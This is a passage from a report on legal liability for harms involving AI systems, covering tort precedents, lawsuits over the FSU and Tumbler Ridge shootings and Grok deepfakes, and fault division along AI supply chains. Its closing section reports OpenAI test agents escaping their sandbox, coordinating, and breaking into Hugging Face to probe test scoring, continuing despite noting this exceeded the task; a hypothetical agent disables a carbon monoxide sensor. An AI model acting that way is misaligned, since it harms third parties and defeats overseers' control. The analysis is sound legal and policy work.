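Ordinary people who use AI to hurt someone are often easy to identify because the victim knows them. Someone who makes a fake nude picture of a former partner, or has a chatbot write false accusations about a neighbour, may be one of only two or three plausible suspects. They usually make no money from it, so even a modest damages award could outweigh the satisfaction of the act. Anger makes people calculate badly, and some have no savings, but many others have a home or wages that a court can take to pay the award.

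Arrest rates are a poor measure of how well the threat deters these groups, because they cover only crimes that were committed. If an office manager considers using an AI agent to read a colleague's email but decides against it after remembering that the company keeps logs, that decision will not appear in any police statistics.

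## Should a developer answer for a crime committed by its user?

When the person who misused an AI system is dead, penniless or unknown, the victim may have nobody to sue except the company that supplied it. The company will argue that somebody else committed the crime. American courts often accept that argument, but there are long-standing exceptions.

### Liability for making a wrong possible

People generally have no legal duty to stop a third party from hurting someone. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, says they may have one if they have custody of the dangerous person or have actively increased the danger.

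"Enabling Torts", a 1999 article by the law professor Robert Rabin, discusses cases in which a defendant is careless because it gives someone else the means or opportunity to do wrong. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver left a truck unlocked in a Washington alley with the key in the ignition. An unknown person drove it away and ran over a pedestrian. A federal appeals court held the truck's owner liable, and the pedestrian did not have to find the thief first.

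*Negligent entrustment* is a narrower rule that applies to someone who hands a dangerous thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to misuse it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a shop sold a rifle to a man who had been drinking heavily, and he then shot his former girlfriend. The Florida Supreme Court held that she could sue the shop.

The truck's owner could not escape liability by calling the theft a superseding cause, because a careful driver takes the key to prevent theft. Choi thinks similar reasoning could defeat the same defence from AI developers who blame a malicious prompt, since courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable danger. A developer has a better defence if someone else has retrained the model and it now behaves very differently.

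Kitchen knife makers can foresee stabbings but don't have to pay for them, because no reasonable precaution would stop a murderer and still let a cook cut meat. Being able to foresee a crime is therefore not enough to make a developer liable. The dispute over AI is largely about whether developers can take a reasonable precaution that knife makers can't.

### The electric-motor argument

Andrew Ng's comparison of AI models to electric motors implies that developers should not answer for their users' crimes. The Argument quotes him as saying that it makes more sense to regulate a blender than the motor inside it, and that a computer maker cannot guarantee that no criminal will use its machines to hack a bank. He thinks the safety of a general-purpose technology depends much more on what people build with it than on the technology itself.

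This argument works for motors because their maker sells them and usually never learns whether one went into a dialysis machine or a bomb. But a hosted model runs on its provider's computers every time somebody uses it. The provider receives the criminal's request and its model writes the answer. The provider can also refuse the request or close the account.

A provider may be unable to tell whether a request comes from a murderer or a crime novelist. Nobody expects telephone companies to pay for crimes committed by people using their networks, but a telephone company only carries what callers say, while a chatbot composes one side of the conversation. The case for liability is therefore stronger when the model gave the criminal something useful than when the criminal merely talked to it.

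### Gun makers

Around 2000, American cities and shooting victims were suing gun makers for supplying dealers who sold to criminals. In 2005, Congress stopped most of these suits with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which protects makers and sellers when somebody else uses a gun to commit a crime.

The Act has exceptions. A victim can still sue a dealer for negligent entrustment if the dealer knew, or should have known, that the buyer was likely to misuse the gun. A victim can also sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation led to the injury. Nine families of people murdered at Sandy Hook school used that exception against Remington, arguing that its advertising broke a Connecticut consumer law, and settled for $73 million in 2022.

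Mexico relied on the same exception when it claimed that American gun manufacturers were aiding and abetting dealers who supplied drug cartels. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. A company aids and abets a crime only if it takes part in it and wants it to succeed. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped with, and the court regarded their failure to supervise dealers as indifference at most.

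AI developers would need new legislation to get similar protection, which some bills propose. Even the gun law, which gives an industry unusually broad protection, leaves a dealer liable if the buyer gave the dealer reason to worry. A gun maker seldom meets its buyers, so it can usually say it had no such warning. OpenAI built ChatGPT and also serves its customers directly, so it resembles both the maker and the dealer.

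### Online platforms

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an attack on an Istanbul nightclub in which a gunman killed 39 people on behalf of the Islamic State. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American anti-terrorism law. They argued that the companies had known for years that the Islamic State was recruiting and raising money on their sites, and had done too little to remove it.

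The Supreme Court again ruled unanimously for the companies. It held that knowing terrorists were among their billions of users did not amount to helping with this attack. The relatives had not alleged that the gunman used the sites to plan it, and the companies' recommendation software treated the group's posts like anyone else's. The justices compared the platforms to mobile phones and email, and described the companies as standing back and watching.

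OpenAI can use some of this reasoning, since it also serves a vast number of people on the same terms. But the plaintiffs suing it say that an identified user discussed a specific attack with its product, a connection that the relatives in *Taamneh* could not show. Both Supreme Court cases also concern aiding and abetting, which requires something close to intent. The court did not decide in either case when a company is negligent, and in *Taamneh* it left open whether a provider might sometimes have a duty to remove a customer it knows to be dangerous.

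### Bars and drunk drivers

American courts once held that only the drinker was to blame for drunk driving, much as Ng holds that only the bomber is to blame for the bomb. Most states now have dram-shop laws, which let victims sue a bar that served someone who was visibly drunk or under age. A bar doesn't have to pay for every customer who later crashes. In Texas it also has a defence if it sent its staff on an approved training course and did not encourage them to break the law.

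In 2011, Rammohan and colleagues reviewed the evidence on how these laws affect traffic deaths for a panel that advises American health officials. The typical study found that deaths in alcohol-related crashes were 6.4 per cent lower where bars could be liable, with results ranging from 3.7 to 11.3 per cent. Many of the studies compared states, and states that let victims sue bars may also do more about drunk driving in other ways.

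Two studies deal with part of that problem. Wagenaar and Holder (1991) studied Texas, where victims brought widely reported suits against bars in 1983 and 1984. Single-vehicle night-time injury crashes, which often involve alcohol, fell by 6.5 per cent after the first suit and a further 5.3 per cent after the second. Dills (2010) studied laws that make adults liable for serving alcohol to minors at home. These laws reduced drunk-driving deaths among people aged 18 to 20 by about 9 per cent and had no effect on deaths in sober crashes, so a general improvement in road safety is an unlikely explanation.

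Making the supplier liable can therefore reduce harm by a third party, even though the supplier controls neither the car nor the driver. The effect on crimes committed with AI could well be smaller, because a fraudster whom one company refuses will probably try another, whereas a drunk customer does not want to crash and may go home if the bartender stops serving. Bartenders can also spot the risk more easily than AI companies can, since slurred speech is a more reliable sign of drunkenness than a question about guns is of a plan to murder someone.

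### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales at Florida State University and wounded five other people. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. She also sued Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, according to EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026).

The complaint alleges that Ikner consulted ChatGPT for months. WUSF's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT role* (2026) reports that he allegedly asked how many victims it would take to make the news and when the student union was busiest. It also reports that records show him using ChatGPT in his car just before the attack. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* adds that ChatGPT allegedly told him even two or three victims would draw more attention if children were among them.

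Joshi's main argument is that OpenAI should have known Ikner was planning an attack. She says "any thinking human" would have realised this from the whole series of conversations, and that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" or was never designed to. The precaution she has in mind is a system that recognises a plan spread over many messages.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave factual answers available across the internet and did not encourage violence. It has told the court that it could not have known what the FSU gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that it is not liable for the criminal use of facts and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported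 on 25 November 2026 that OpenAI had asked the judge to dismiss the amended versions of several suits over the shooting. No ruling was known at the start of December.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI had much more warning before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at the local secondary school, then herself.

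OpenAI has admitted several of the important facts. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026), the company said that its staff had flagged Van Rootselaar's behaviour but did not go to the police, and that she got around a ban by using a second account. OpenAI had banned her in June 2025, eight months before the attack. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for the failure to notify the police.

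The plaintiffs allege that an automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that the safety team recommended telling the police, and that OpenAI's leaders overruled the team. They particularly blame one executive, Chris Lehane. The company's strategy chief calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

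British Columbia and the local school district filed their own suit in September, seeking the cost of a new school, among other things. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes their argument that OpenAI could easily have called the police. It had the user's name, email address and internet addresses, and its privacy terms allowed it to share them with the authorities to protect the public. According to the complaint, the company's leaders applied a "higher threshold" and concluded that the threat was not credible and imminent.

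The plaintiffs still have to show that OpenAI owed this duty to strangers. In *Tarasoff* (1976), a patient told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and then killed her. California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a patient's intended victim, because therapist and patient have a special relationship. The plaintiffs could ask a court to find a similar relationship between a chatbot company and its user, or try to prove that ChatGPT made the danger worse. British Columbia alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the shooter's violent ideas. Outsiders cannot check this, because OpenAI has given the conversations to the police but not to the province.

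The province's claim that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting looks weak after *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, because nothing published suggests that anyone at the company wanted the attack to succeed. The negligence claim is stronger, though the plaintiffs must also prove that a call to the police would have prevented the attack.

So far the two sides have mostly fought over where to hold the trial. OpenAI wants it in British Columbia because the case involves the province's police, mental-health care, gun rules and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The location matters a great deal to the families, whose lawyers say that Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000 and usually gives the relatives of a wrongfully killed child nothing. In November, OpenAI also argued that conversations with AI deserve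 the same constitutional protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). No court is known to have decided whether the company was negligent.

### St. Clair v. X.AI

In the third case, Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator who has a child with Elon Musk, sued his company xAI in January 2026. She alleges that people on Musk's social network X asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress her in photographs, including one taken when she was 14, and that Grok did so and posted the results. Stone (2026), in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, points out that the suit names only the company and does not identify the users who wrote the prompts.

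If Ashley St. Clair's account is accurate, the company knew Grok was altering images of her. The Independent's *Ashley St. Clair sues Elon Musk's xAI over explicit photos* reports her claim that she objected publicly and that Grok promised not to alter her images again without her consent. More images followed. She says that when she reported them, X replied that it had found no violation, and that much of the material stayed online for more than seven days.

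The day before she sued, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing in places where that is illegal. It also restricted image editing to paying customers to make users more accountable, according to The Independent's *Mother of Elon Musk's child sues his AI company*. These changes suggest that a safeguard was possible earlier, but American courts generally don't accept a later improvement as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to fix their products.

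xAI can sometimes find the users too. In July 2026 it sued a man who had allegedly used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. That does not excuse xAI if St. Clair is right, because Grok itself made and published the pictures. On her account, Grok comes closer than ChatGPT to having committed the wrong instead of merely enabling it.

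The courts have not decided that either. A New York judge refused St. Clair's request for an emergency order in January and later declined to pause the transfer of her case to Texas. xAI says she agreed to sue only in Texas when she accepted its terms of service, and in October a Texas judge allowed xAI's own suit against her over those terms to continue, according to Clough (2026), in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*. A victim who had never used the service could not have broken such an agreement. Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI hauled into court over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon also sued Musk's companies over Grok's images in November.

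### Paying only for knowledge or carelessness

A rule between immunity and strict liability would hold a developer liable for a user's crime only if the developer knew of the misuse and failed to respond reasonably, or left out a reasonable safeguard. A newspaper editorial reprinted by DT Next says existing American law is already close to this, since companies are generally liable if they knew or should have known about their products' dangers.

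St. Clair would have the best claim under this rule. If her allegations are true, she told the company about the misuse, and it could have prevented more but did not act in time. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could prove that OpenAI knew of alarming conversations, but the company responded by closing the account, and a jury would have to decide whether that was enough. Joshi would have to rely on the missing safeguard, because the complaint, as reported, does not depend on anyone at OpenAI having read Ikner's messages before the attack.

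Both halves of the rule are necessary. If only knowledge counted, OpenAI would have been safer from liability if it had never looked for threats, since its own monitoring produced the evidence against it in the Tumbler Ridge cases. A duty to take reasonable precautions removes much of the advantage of not looking, because deliberately ignoring obvious abuse could itself be careless.

What counts as reasonable depends on whom a mistake would hurt. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning a shooting. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000 would flag 45 planners and about 50,000 innocent people. If the company reported everyone flagged, police would investigate more than 1,000 innocent people for each planner. If human reviewers first cleared 99 per cent of the false alarms without missing a planner, police would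 still investigate about 11 innocent people for each planner.

Wrongly refusing to answer a user does much less harm than wrongly reporting one to the police. A novelist who asks when a building is busiest loses a detail for a chapter if the company refuses to answer, but may find armed officers at the door if it calls the police. A sensible court would therefore expect a company to stop helping on fairly weak evidence, and to call the police only on strong evidence, such as a named target or a date. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several conversations, according to Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI*. It has since said that it has improved how it assesses threats and detects people who return after a ban. If such checks become standard, a company that leaves them out will find it harder to claim that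 it took reasonable care.

This rule would still encourage some of the monitoring that Buterin fears, but much less than strict liability would. Legislators could make the rule more predictable by listing the warning signs that require action, as dram-shop laws do with visible drunkenness.

### The rule for open-weight models

Ng's motor comparison is much more accurate for downloadable models, because their developers will rarely know of a particular crime in advance. The Argument rejects the comparison for chatbots but accepts that the original developer may not be responsible when a user retrains a model on their own computer to misuse it.

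The developer can still be careless before release. Some people will remove the model's refusals, so the developer should test what the model can do without them. If the model then offers little more than a library, publishing it is no more careless than selling a motor. If it gives an amateur working help with a biological weapon that they could not get elsewhere, publishing it is more like leaving the key in a truck, and the developer can never take the model back.

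Even then, the victim would have to connect the release to the crime. A developer could argue that the criminal would have caused the same injury with one of several similar models. That argument gets stronger as more capable models become available, and weaker if the developer was the first to release a dangerous ability. A business that runs somebody else's open model as a service receives the requests and can refuse them, so under this rule it would have the same duties towards its users' victims as OpenAI has.

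## How is fault divided when many parties shaped the system?

OpenAI trained ChatGPT's model and also ran the service, so the families suing over the two shootings have only one AI company to blame. Many AI products have a longer supply chain. One company trains a base model on data that others collected, and another fine-tunes it for a particular job. A deployer writes the model's standing instructions and decides which accounts and machines it can control, and then a user gives it a task. When many people's choices contribute to an injury and no single choice looks decisive, the problem is called diffuse causation.

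Suppose a small property manager rents a maintenance agent from a deployer, which built it on a large developer's model and fine-tuned it on old repair records. An alarm keeps sounding in one building's boiler room, and the manager tells the agent to stop it. The agent switches off the carbon monoxide sensor. A tenant suffers permanent brain damage, and her care and lost earnings come to $10 million.

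### What the tenant has to prove

Arguments about AI liability often confuse three questions that the tenant's lawyers must treat separately: whether the AI caused the injury, which party's choice was decisive, and whether she can prove it with records that the defendants hold.

The AI's part is clear here if a log records the agent switching off the sensor, but in other cases it is disputed. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool used by the American insurer UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs say the tool denied care that physicians had approved, and that the company knew the tool was wrong 90 per cent of the time. UnitedHealth replies that the tool was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If the reviewers decided independently, the tool's errors may not have harmed anyone.

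Courts usually treat an act as a cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it, so an injury can have several causes. The tenant would not have been harmed if the manager had sent a plumber. She also would not have been harmed if the deployer had made the agent ask before touching a safety sensor and the manager had then said no. But if the manager was in a hurry and would have approved anything, leaving out the approval step did not cause her injury, even if it was careless.

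With software, experts can sometimes test such claims by running the task again. Let p₁ be the chance of the harmful act with the careless choice and p₀ the chance without it. If the choice never prevents the act, the probability that it was responsible on a given occasion is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose the fine-tuned model switches off the sensor in 60 of 100 runs and the original model does so in 5. The probability that the fine-tuning was responsible is 55/60, or about 92 per cent, easily enough for a civil court. If the original model does it in 40 runs, the probability falls to 33 per cent, and the claim about fine-tuning fails even though the fine-tuning made the accident more likely. For the claim to succeed, the fine-tuning must have more than doubled the risk, a test that some American courts have used in cases about drugs.

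The tenant can run this experiment only if somebody kept both versions of the model, the agent's instructions and the sensor readings it received, and she has none of these herself. The evidence is even harder to gather when agents delegate. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard Law School points out that one agent may distribute a task among thousands of others, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

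A California law in force since January 2026 deals with only part of this. According to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that somebody else was more at fault, so the tenant's three defendants could still blame one another.

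### Hilbert's five layers

Writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposed a way to divide fault among the parties who shape an AI system. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, he divides the human choices behind the system into five layers. For each layer, he asks who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility.

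The layers are the system's objective, its training and alignment, its deployment, the user's instructions, and care after release. In the tenant's case, the developer set the objective by rewarding the model for completing tasks, and may have given too little weight to how it completed them. The developer also trained the base model, which the deployer then fine-tuned on records in which technicians had dismissed most sensor alerts as false. In deployment, the deployer let the agent switch off any sensor without approval. The manager gave the instruction and did not ask why the alarm was sounding. Suppose also that, after release, two other customers told the deployer about disabled sensors and it did nothing.

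Hilbert thinks a company can be responsible for a known kind of failure even if it couldn't have predicted the exact output. The deployer had two warnings about disabled sensors, so it would struggle to argue that this accident was unforeseeable. The developer has a better argument, because it may not have known that anyone had connected its model to a boiler room.

The framework is most useful for making sure that a court overlooks nobody. It does not weigh the layers against each other, and Hilbert says it cannot turn a model's behaviour into percentages of fault. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a more detailed approach, a graph of who influenced whom that also records what the AI was pursuing, what it could predict and what safeguards it had. With either approach, a jury would still have to decide the percentages.

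### Dividing a $10 million loss

Suppose the jury puts 50 per cent of the fault on the manager, 30 per cent on the deployer and 20 per cent on the developer. The manager's company has no assets and no insurance. Under *several liability*, each party owes only its own share, so the tenant collects $3 million from the deployer and $2 million from the developer, and bears the other $5 million herself. Under joint and several liability she collects the whole $10 million.

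Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed these rules for an experiment with mock jurors and found that American law usually divides an insolvent party's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The deployer and the developer would ultimately split the manager's $5 million three to two, whichever company the tenant collected from. If the deployer is a start-up that also goes bankrupt, the developer pays everything.

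| Rule | User pays | Deployer pays | Developer pays | Tenant bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $0 | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Joint and several liability | $0 | $6 million | $4 million | $0 |
| Several liability, deployer also insolvent | $0 | $0 | $2 million | $8 million |
| Joint and several liability, deployer also insolvent | $0 | $0 | $10 million | $0 |

A law could require users to pay first, as Buterin prefers, and still hold the other parties jointly and severally liable. The order would make no difference in this tenant's case, because the manager has no money. If the manager had $1 million, the two companies would owe $9 million between them instead of $10 million. Under such a law, whoever is solvent pays most of the cost of a large accident, and that will often be the developer.

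This resembles residual developer liability, except that a developer must be at fault before it owes anything. A developer that the jury finds even 1 per cent at fault could have to pay the whole $10 million, while one found to have been careful owes nothing. The developer therefore has a strong reason to test its model and keep proof of the tests. It also has a reason to refuse deployers who cannot show that they are insured, which brings back some of the gatekeeping that Buterin fears.

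Many states soften this rule by applying joint and several liability only to a defendant whose fault reaches a threshold, often about half. Neither company reaches 50 per cent here, so the tenant would again recover $5 million. Under a threshold, the outcome can also depend on how a court groups the shares. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The court added the two shares, which put the employer over the state's 60 per cent threshold and made it liable for the full amount. In an AI supply chain of many independent companies, each might stay below the threshold, and then none would be liable for the full amount.

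### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Colorado has passed a law that divides fault along the supply chain, but only for discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies from January 2027 to decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. The law defines a "deployer" as any business that uses an automated system to make or influence such a decision, which includes employers and landlords that this report would call users.

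If a rejected applicant sues under the state's anti-discrimination laws, the court must decide how much of the fault lies with the deployer and how much with the developer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. A company that sells a tool for scheduling interviews would owe nothing if an employer ignored the documentation and used the tool to rank candidates by age.

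The law does not create any new joint and several liability. Suppose a court awards an applicant $200,000 and puts 70 per cent of the fault on an employer that has since gone bankrupt and 30 per cent on a software company. Unless existing law lets the applicant collect more, the software company pays $60,000 and the applicant loses the other $140,000.

Colorado's law voids contract clauses that shift a party's liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination to the other party, although both may still buy insurance. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that developers and deployers, as corporations, can negotiate the division of risk themselves. That may be true of two large companies, but a start-up that depends on one developer's model has to accept whatever terms the developer offers. A clause that shifts the whole loss to the start-up would also remove much of the developer's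 reason to be careful. Colorado's approach avoids this, but it leads to more arguments about each party's percentage of fault.

### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

Juries decide those percentages in many American cases, and jurors may be inclined to blame the machine. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 Americans, whom they recruited online. Each judged two of four invented accidents, all with a $100,000 loss:

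- A scammer used a fan's fake recording of an influencer's voice to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped.
- A man with kidney disease followed a friend's advice to fast on top of an AI diet plan.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later repeated passages to strangers.
- An agent that was supposed to fix a restaurant's slow website deleted a neighbouring shop's records.

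Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that both developed and deployed it. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case, most often for the leaked novel and the deleted records, where the system had clearly contributed to the harm.

The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked for new figures. For the novel, three people had each assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI. One moved the AI's 15 points to the company. Another divided them among the author, company and editor in proportion to their existing shares. The third cut the company's share to 30 per cent, even though the AI was its product, and raised the author's to 25 and the editor's to 45.

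In 73 per cent of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the company took on less than the AI's full share of blame, and the victim, the user or both took on more. This comparison is based on the assumption that the company ought to absorb the AI's whole share. A proportional split is a fairer baseline, and the company still took on less than its proportional share in 27 per cent of answers. If jurors in the tenant's case moved 10 points of fault from the developer to the penniless manager, the tenant would lose $1 million under several liability and nothing under joint and several liability. If they moved the 10 points to her, she would normally lose $1 million under either rule.

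To test whether jurors would bend their findings to help the victim, the researchers told some participants in the last stage about a rule with a sharp cut-off, such as one making a company liable for everything once its share of the fault reaches 51 per cent. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had not heard about one. One participant raised the company's share from 10 per cent to exactly 51, citing a promise by the company that did not appear in the case.

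Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely impose joint and several liability on companies and users who are careless with generative AI. The evidence that this would be safe is fairly weak. For the 51 per cent rule, the results are compatible with anything from a slight fall in findings that favoured the victim to a rise of about 15 percentage points. All the participants had a university degree, and they read short summaries alone, without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors to persuade them. The finding about misplaced blame is more convincing, because the same people changed their answers about the same facts.

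### When nobody knows whose model it was

In the fake-kidnapping case, the police know that the scammer played one of the fan's recordings, but not which one, and only one of the recordings came from an AI tool. California's highest court faced similar uncertainty in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit his eye. He couldn't tell whose it was, so the court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he had not fired it.

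The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Daughters of women who had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, developed cancer many years later and could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. Under the court's rule of *market-share liability*, each manufacturer in the case pays according to its share of sales, unless it proves it could not have supplied the mother's pills.

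Unlike DES pills, AI models are not practically identical. Suppose company A has 60 per cent of the market and its model refuses 99 per cent of requests to write fraudulent emails. Company B has 40 per cent and its model refuses 20 per cent. If fraudsters choose models in proportion to market share, then of every 1,000 attempts A's model completes 6 and B's completes 320. Under market-share liability, A would pay 60 per cent of the damages for less than 2 per cent of the emails, and its safety work would not reduce its share. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to guns, partly because guns are not interchangeable and their makers did not all sell them in the same way.

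A court could weight each company's share by how often its model complies in tests. This would be fairer and reward refusals, but it would require regular independent testing of every model, including open ones that people have altered. Even with this weighting, market-share liability would not help the tenant, because she knows whose model it was. Her difficulty is that several companies contributed to the same accident.

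### Records and presumptions

Better records would help her more. Colorado requires developers and deployers to keep records for at least three years, including, where relevant, the system's version numbers and a list of changes. Someone who receives an adverse decision can also ask for the names of the system and its developer, and so find out whom to sue. But the records are meant to show that a company complied with the statute. The law doesn't require them to include the system's inputs and outputs in a particular case, which experts would need to run it again.

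When records are missing, a *presumption* helps the victim because the court assumes a fact in the victim's favour until the defendant disproves it. Hilbert proposes one that would require a company to show it took adequate care whenever a foreseeable harm occurs. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to software put on the market after 9 December 2026, contains several. If a company fails to disclose evidence the court has ordered, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes that an established defect caused the damage if that kind of defect typically causes that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The directive also makes businesses that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable.

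The main advantage of these rules is that they penalize poor record-keeping. But they can also hold a careful company liable when it no longer has the means to defend itself. The publisher of an open-weight model can produce its safety tests, but it cannot show what a copy altered by a stranger did two years later. A fair presumption would therefore cover only the decisions a party controlled, and whoever altered the model would have to answer questions about the alteration.

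### Does charging the user avoid the problem?

If the property manager were strictly liable for whatever its agent did, the tenant would only have to prove that the agent switched off the sensor and that this injured her. She would not need to know anything about training data or fine-tuning. This is an advantage of user liability, and it lets a victim collect from a solvent defendant before the companies have settled how to divide the fault.

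The dispute over the supply chain would still happen, but later. A manager that had paid $10 million would try to recover some of it from the deployer, which would then turn to the developer. They would argue over the same choices using the same records. A business with lawyers and a contract is better able to do this than an injured tenant, so moving the dispute helps somewhat. It helps much less under negligence, because the manager would argue that no reasonable customer would have expected the agent to disable a safety device, and the tenant would need to know how the agent worked to respond.

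User liability may also fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame falls on the human nearest to a failure, even one who had little control over it. JOLT Digest, published by a Harvard law and technology journal, discusses the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182. The automatic throttle malfunctioned, and the pilots, who were used to it working well, did not watch the engine instruments for several minutes. A property manager who has watched an AI agent handle hundreds of alarms correctly is in a similar position.

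If the manager has no money, user liability does not even postpone the problem of dividing fault. To collect anything, the tenant has to sue the deployer and the developer and prove which of their choices led to the sensor being off.

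## Who answers when an AI agent does harm that nobody asked for?

The property manager told the agent to stop an alarm, and the agent switched off a safety sensor to do it. Buterin argues for holding users liable on the assumption that the user decides what the AI does. A fraudster who asks for fake bank emails does decide that. But someone who gives an agent a lawful task chooses only the goal, and the agent may pursue it by unlawful means that the user never considered.

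The best-documented example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have all published accounts of it.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI set the task while testing two models on ExploitGym, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left off the filters that normally stop them from helping with attacks. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

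Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. The agents kept going, using weaknesses in a server on OpenAI's network to exchange messages and reach the internet. On 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face, using previously unknown flaws in its systems and login details they had found online.

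*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that these agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The attack gained them nothing because they already had answers that would have passed, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them.

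Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One wrote that its instructions covered the "exploit target, not external HF", but it carried on after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part. METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, though they say these tools are often unreliable. Their exact counts are less certain than their general account.

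Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events but still didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the break-in began. If OpenAI had not come forward, Hugging Face might still not have known whom to sue.

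OpenAI accepts that its models carried out the attack, that the attack "should never have occurred" and that staff missed early signs. According to its technical report, staff traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run on 27 June, and the on-call team advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day.

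None of this is an admission of legal liability. Hugging Face has not sued. Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, citing Politico, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general have told OpenAI to keep its records because it may have broken state and federal law.

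### One company in two roles

OpenAI had both trained and used the models, so it would be the defendant under either user liability or developer liability. A rule limited to businesses that supply AI to others might not have covered the research model, since OpenAI had offered it to nobody. Weil points out that most existing and proposed AI regulation has a similar gap, because it applies only once a company releases a model externally.

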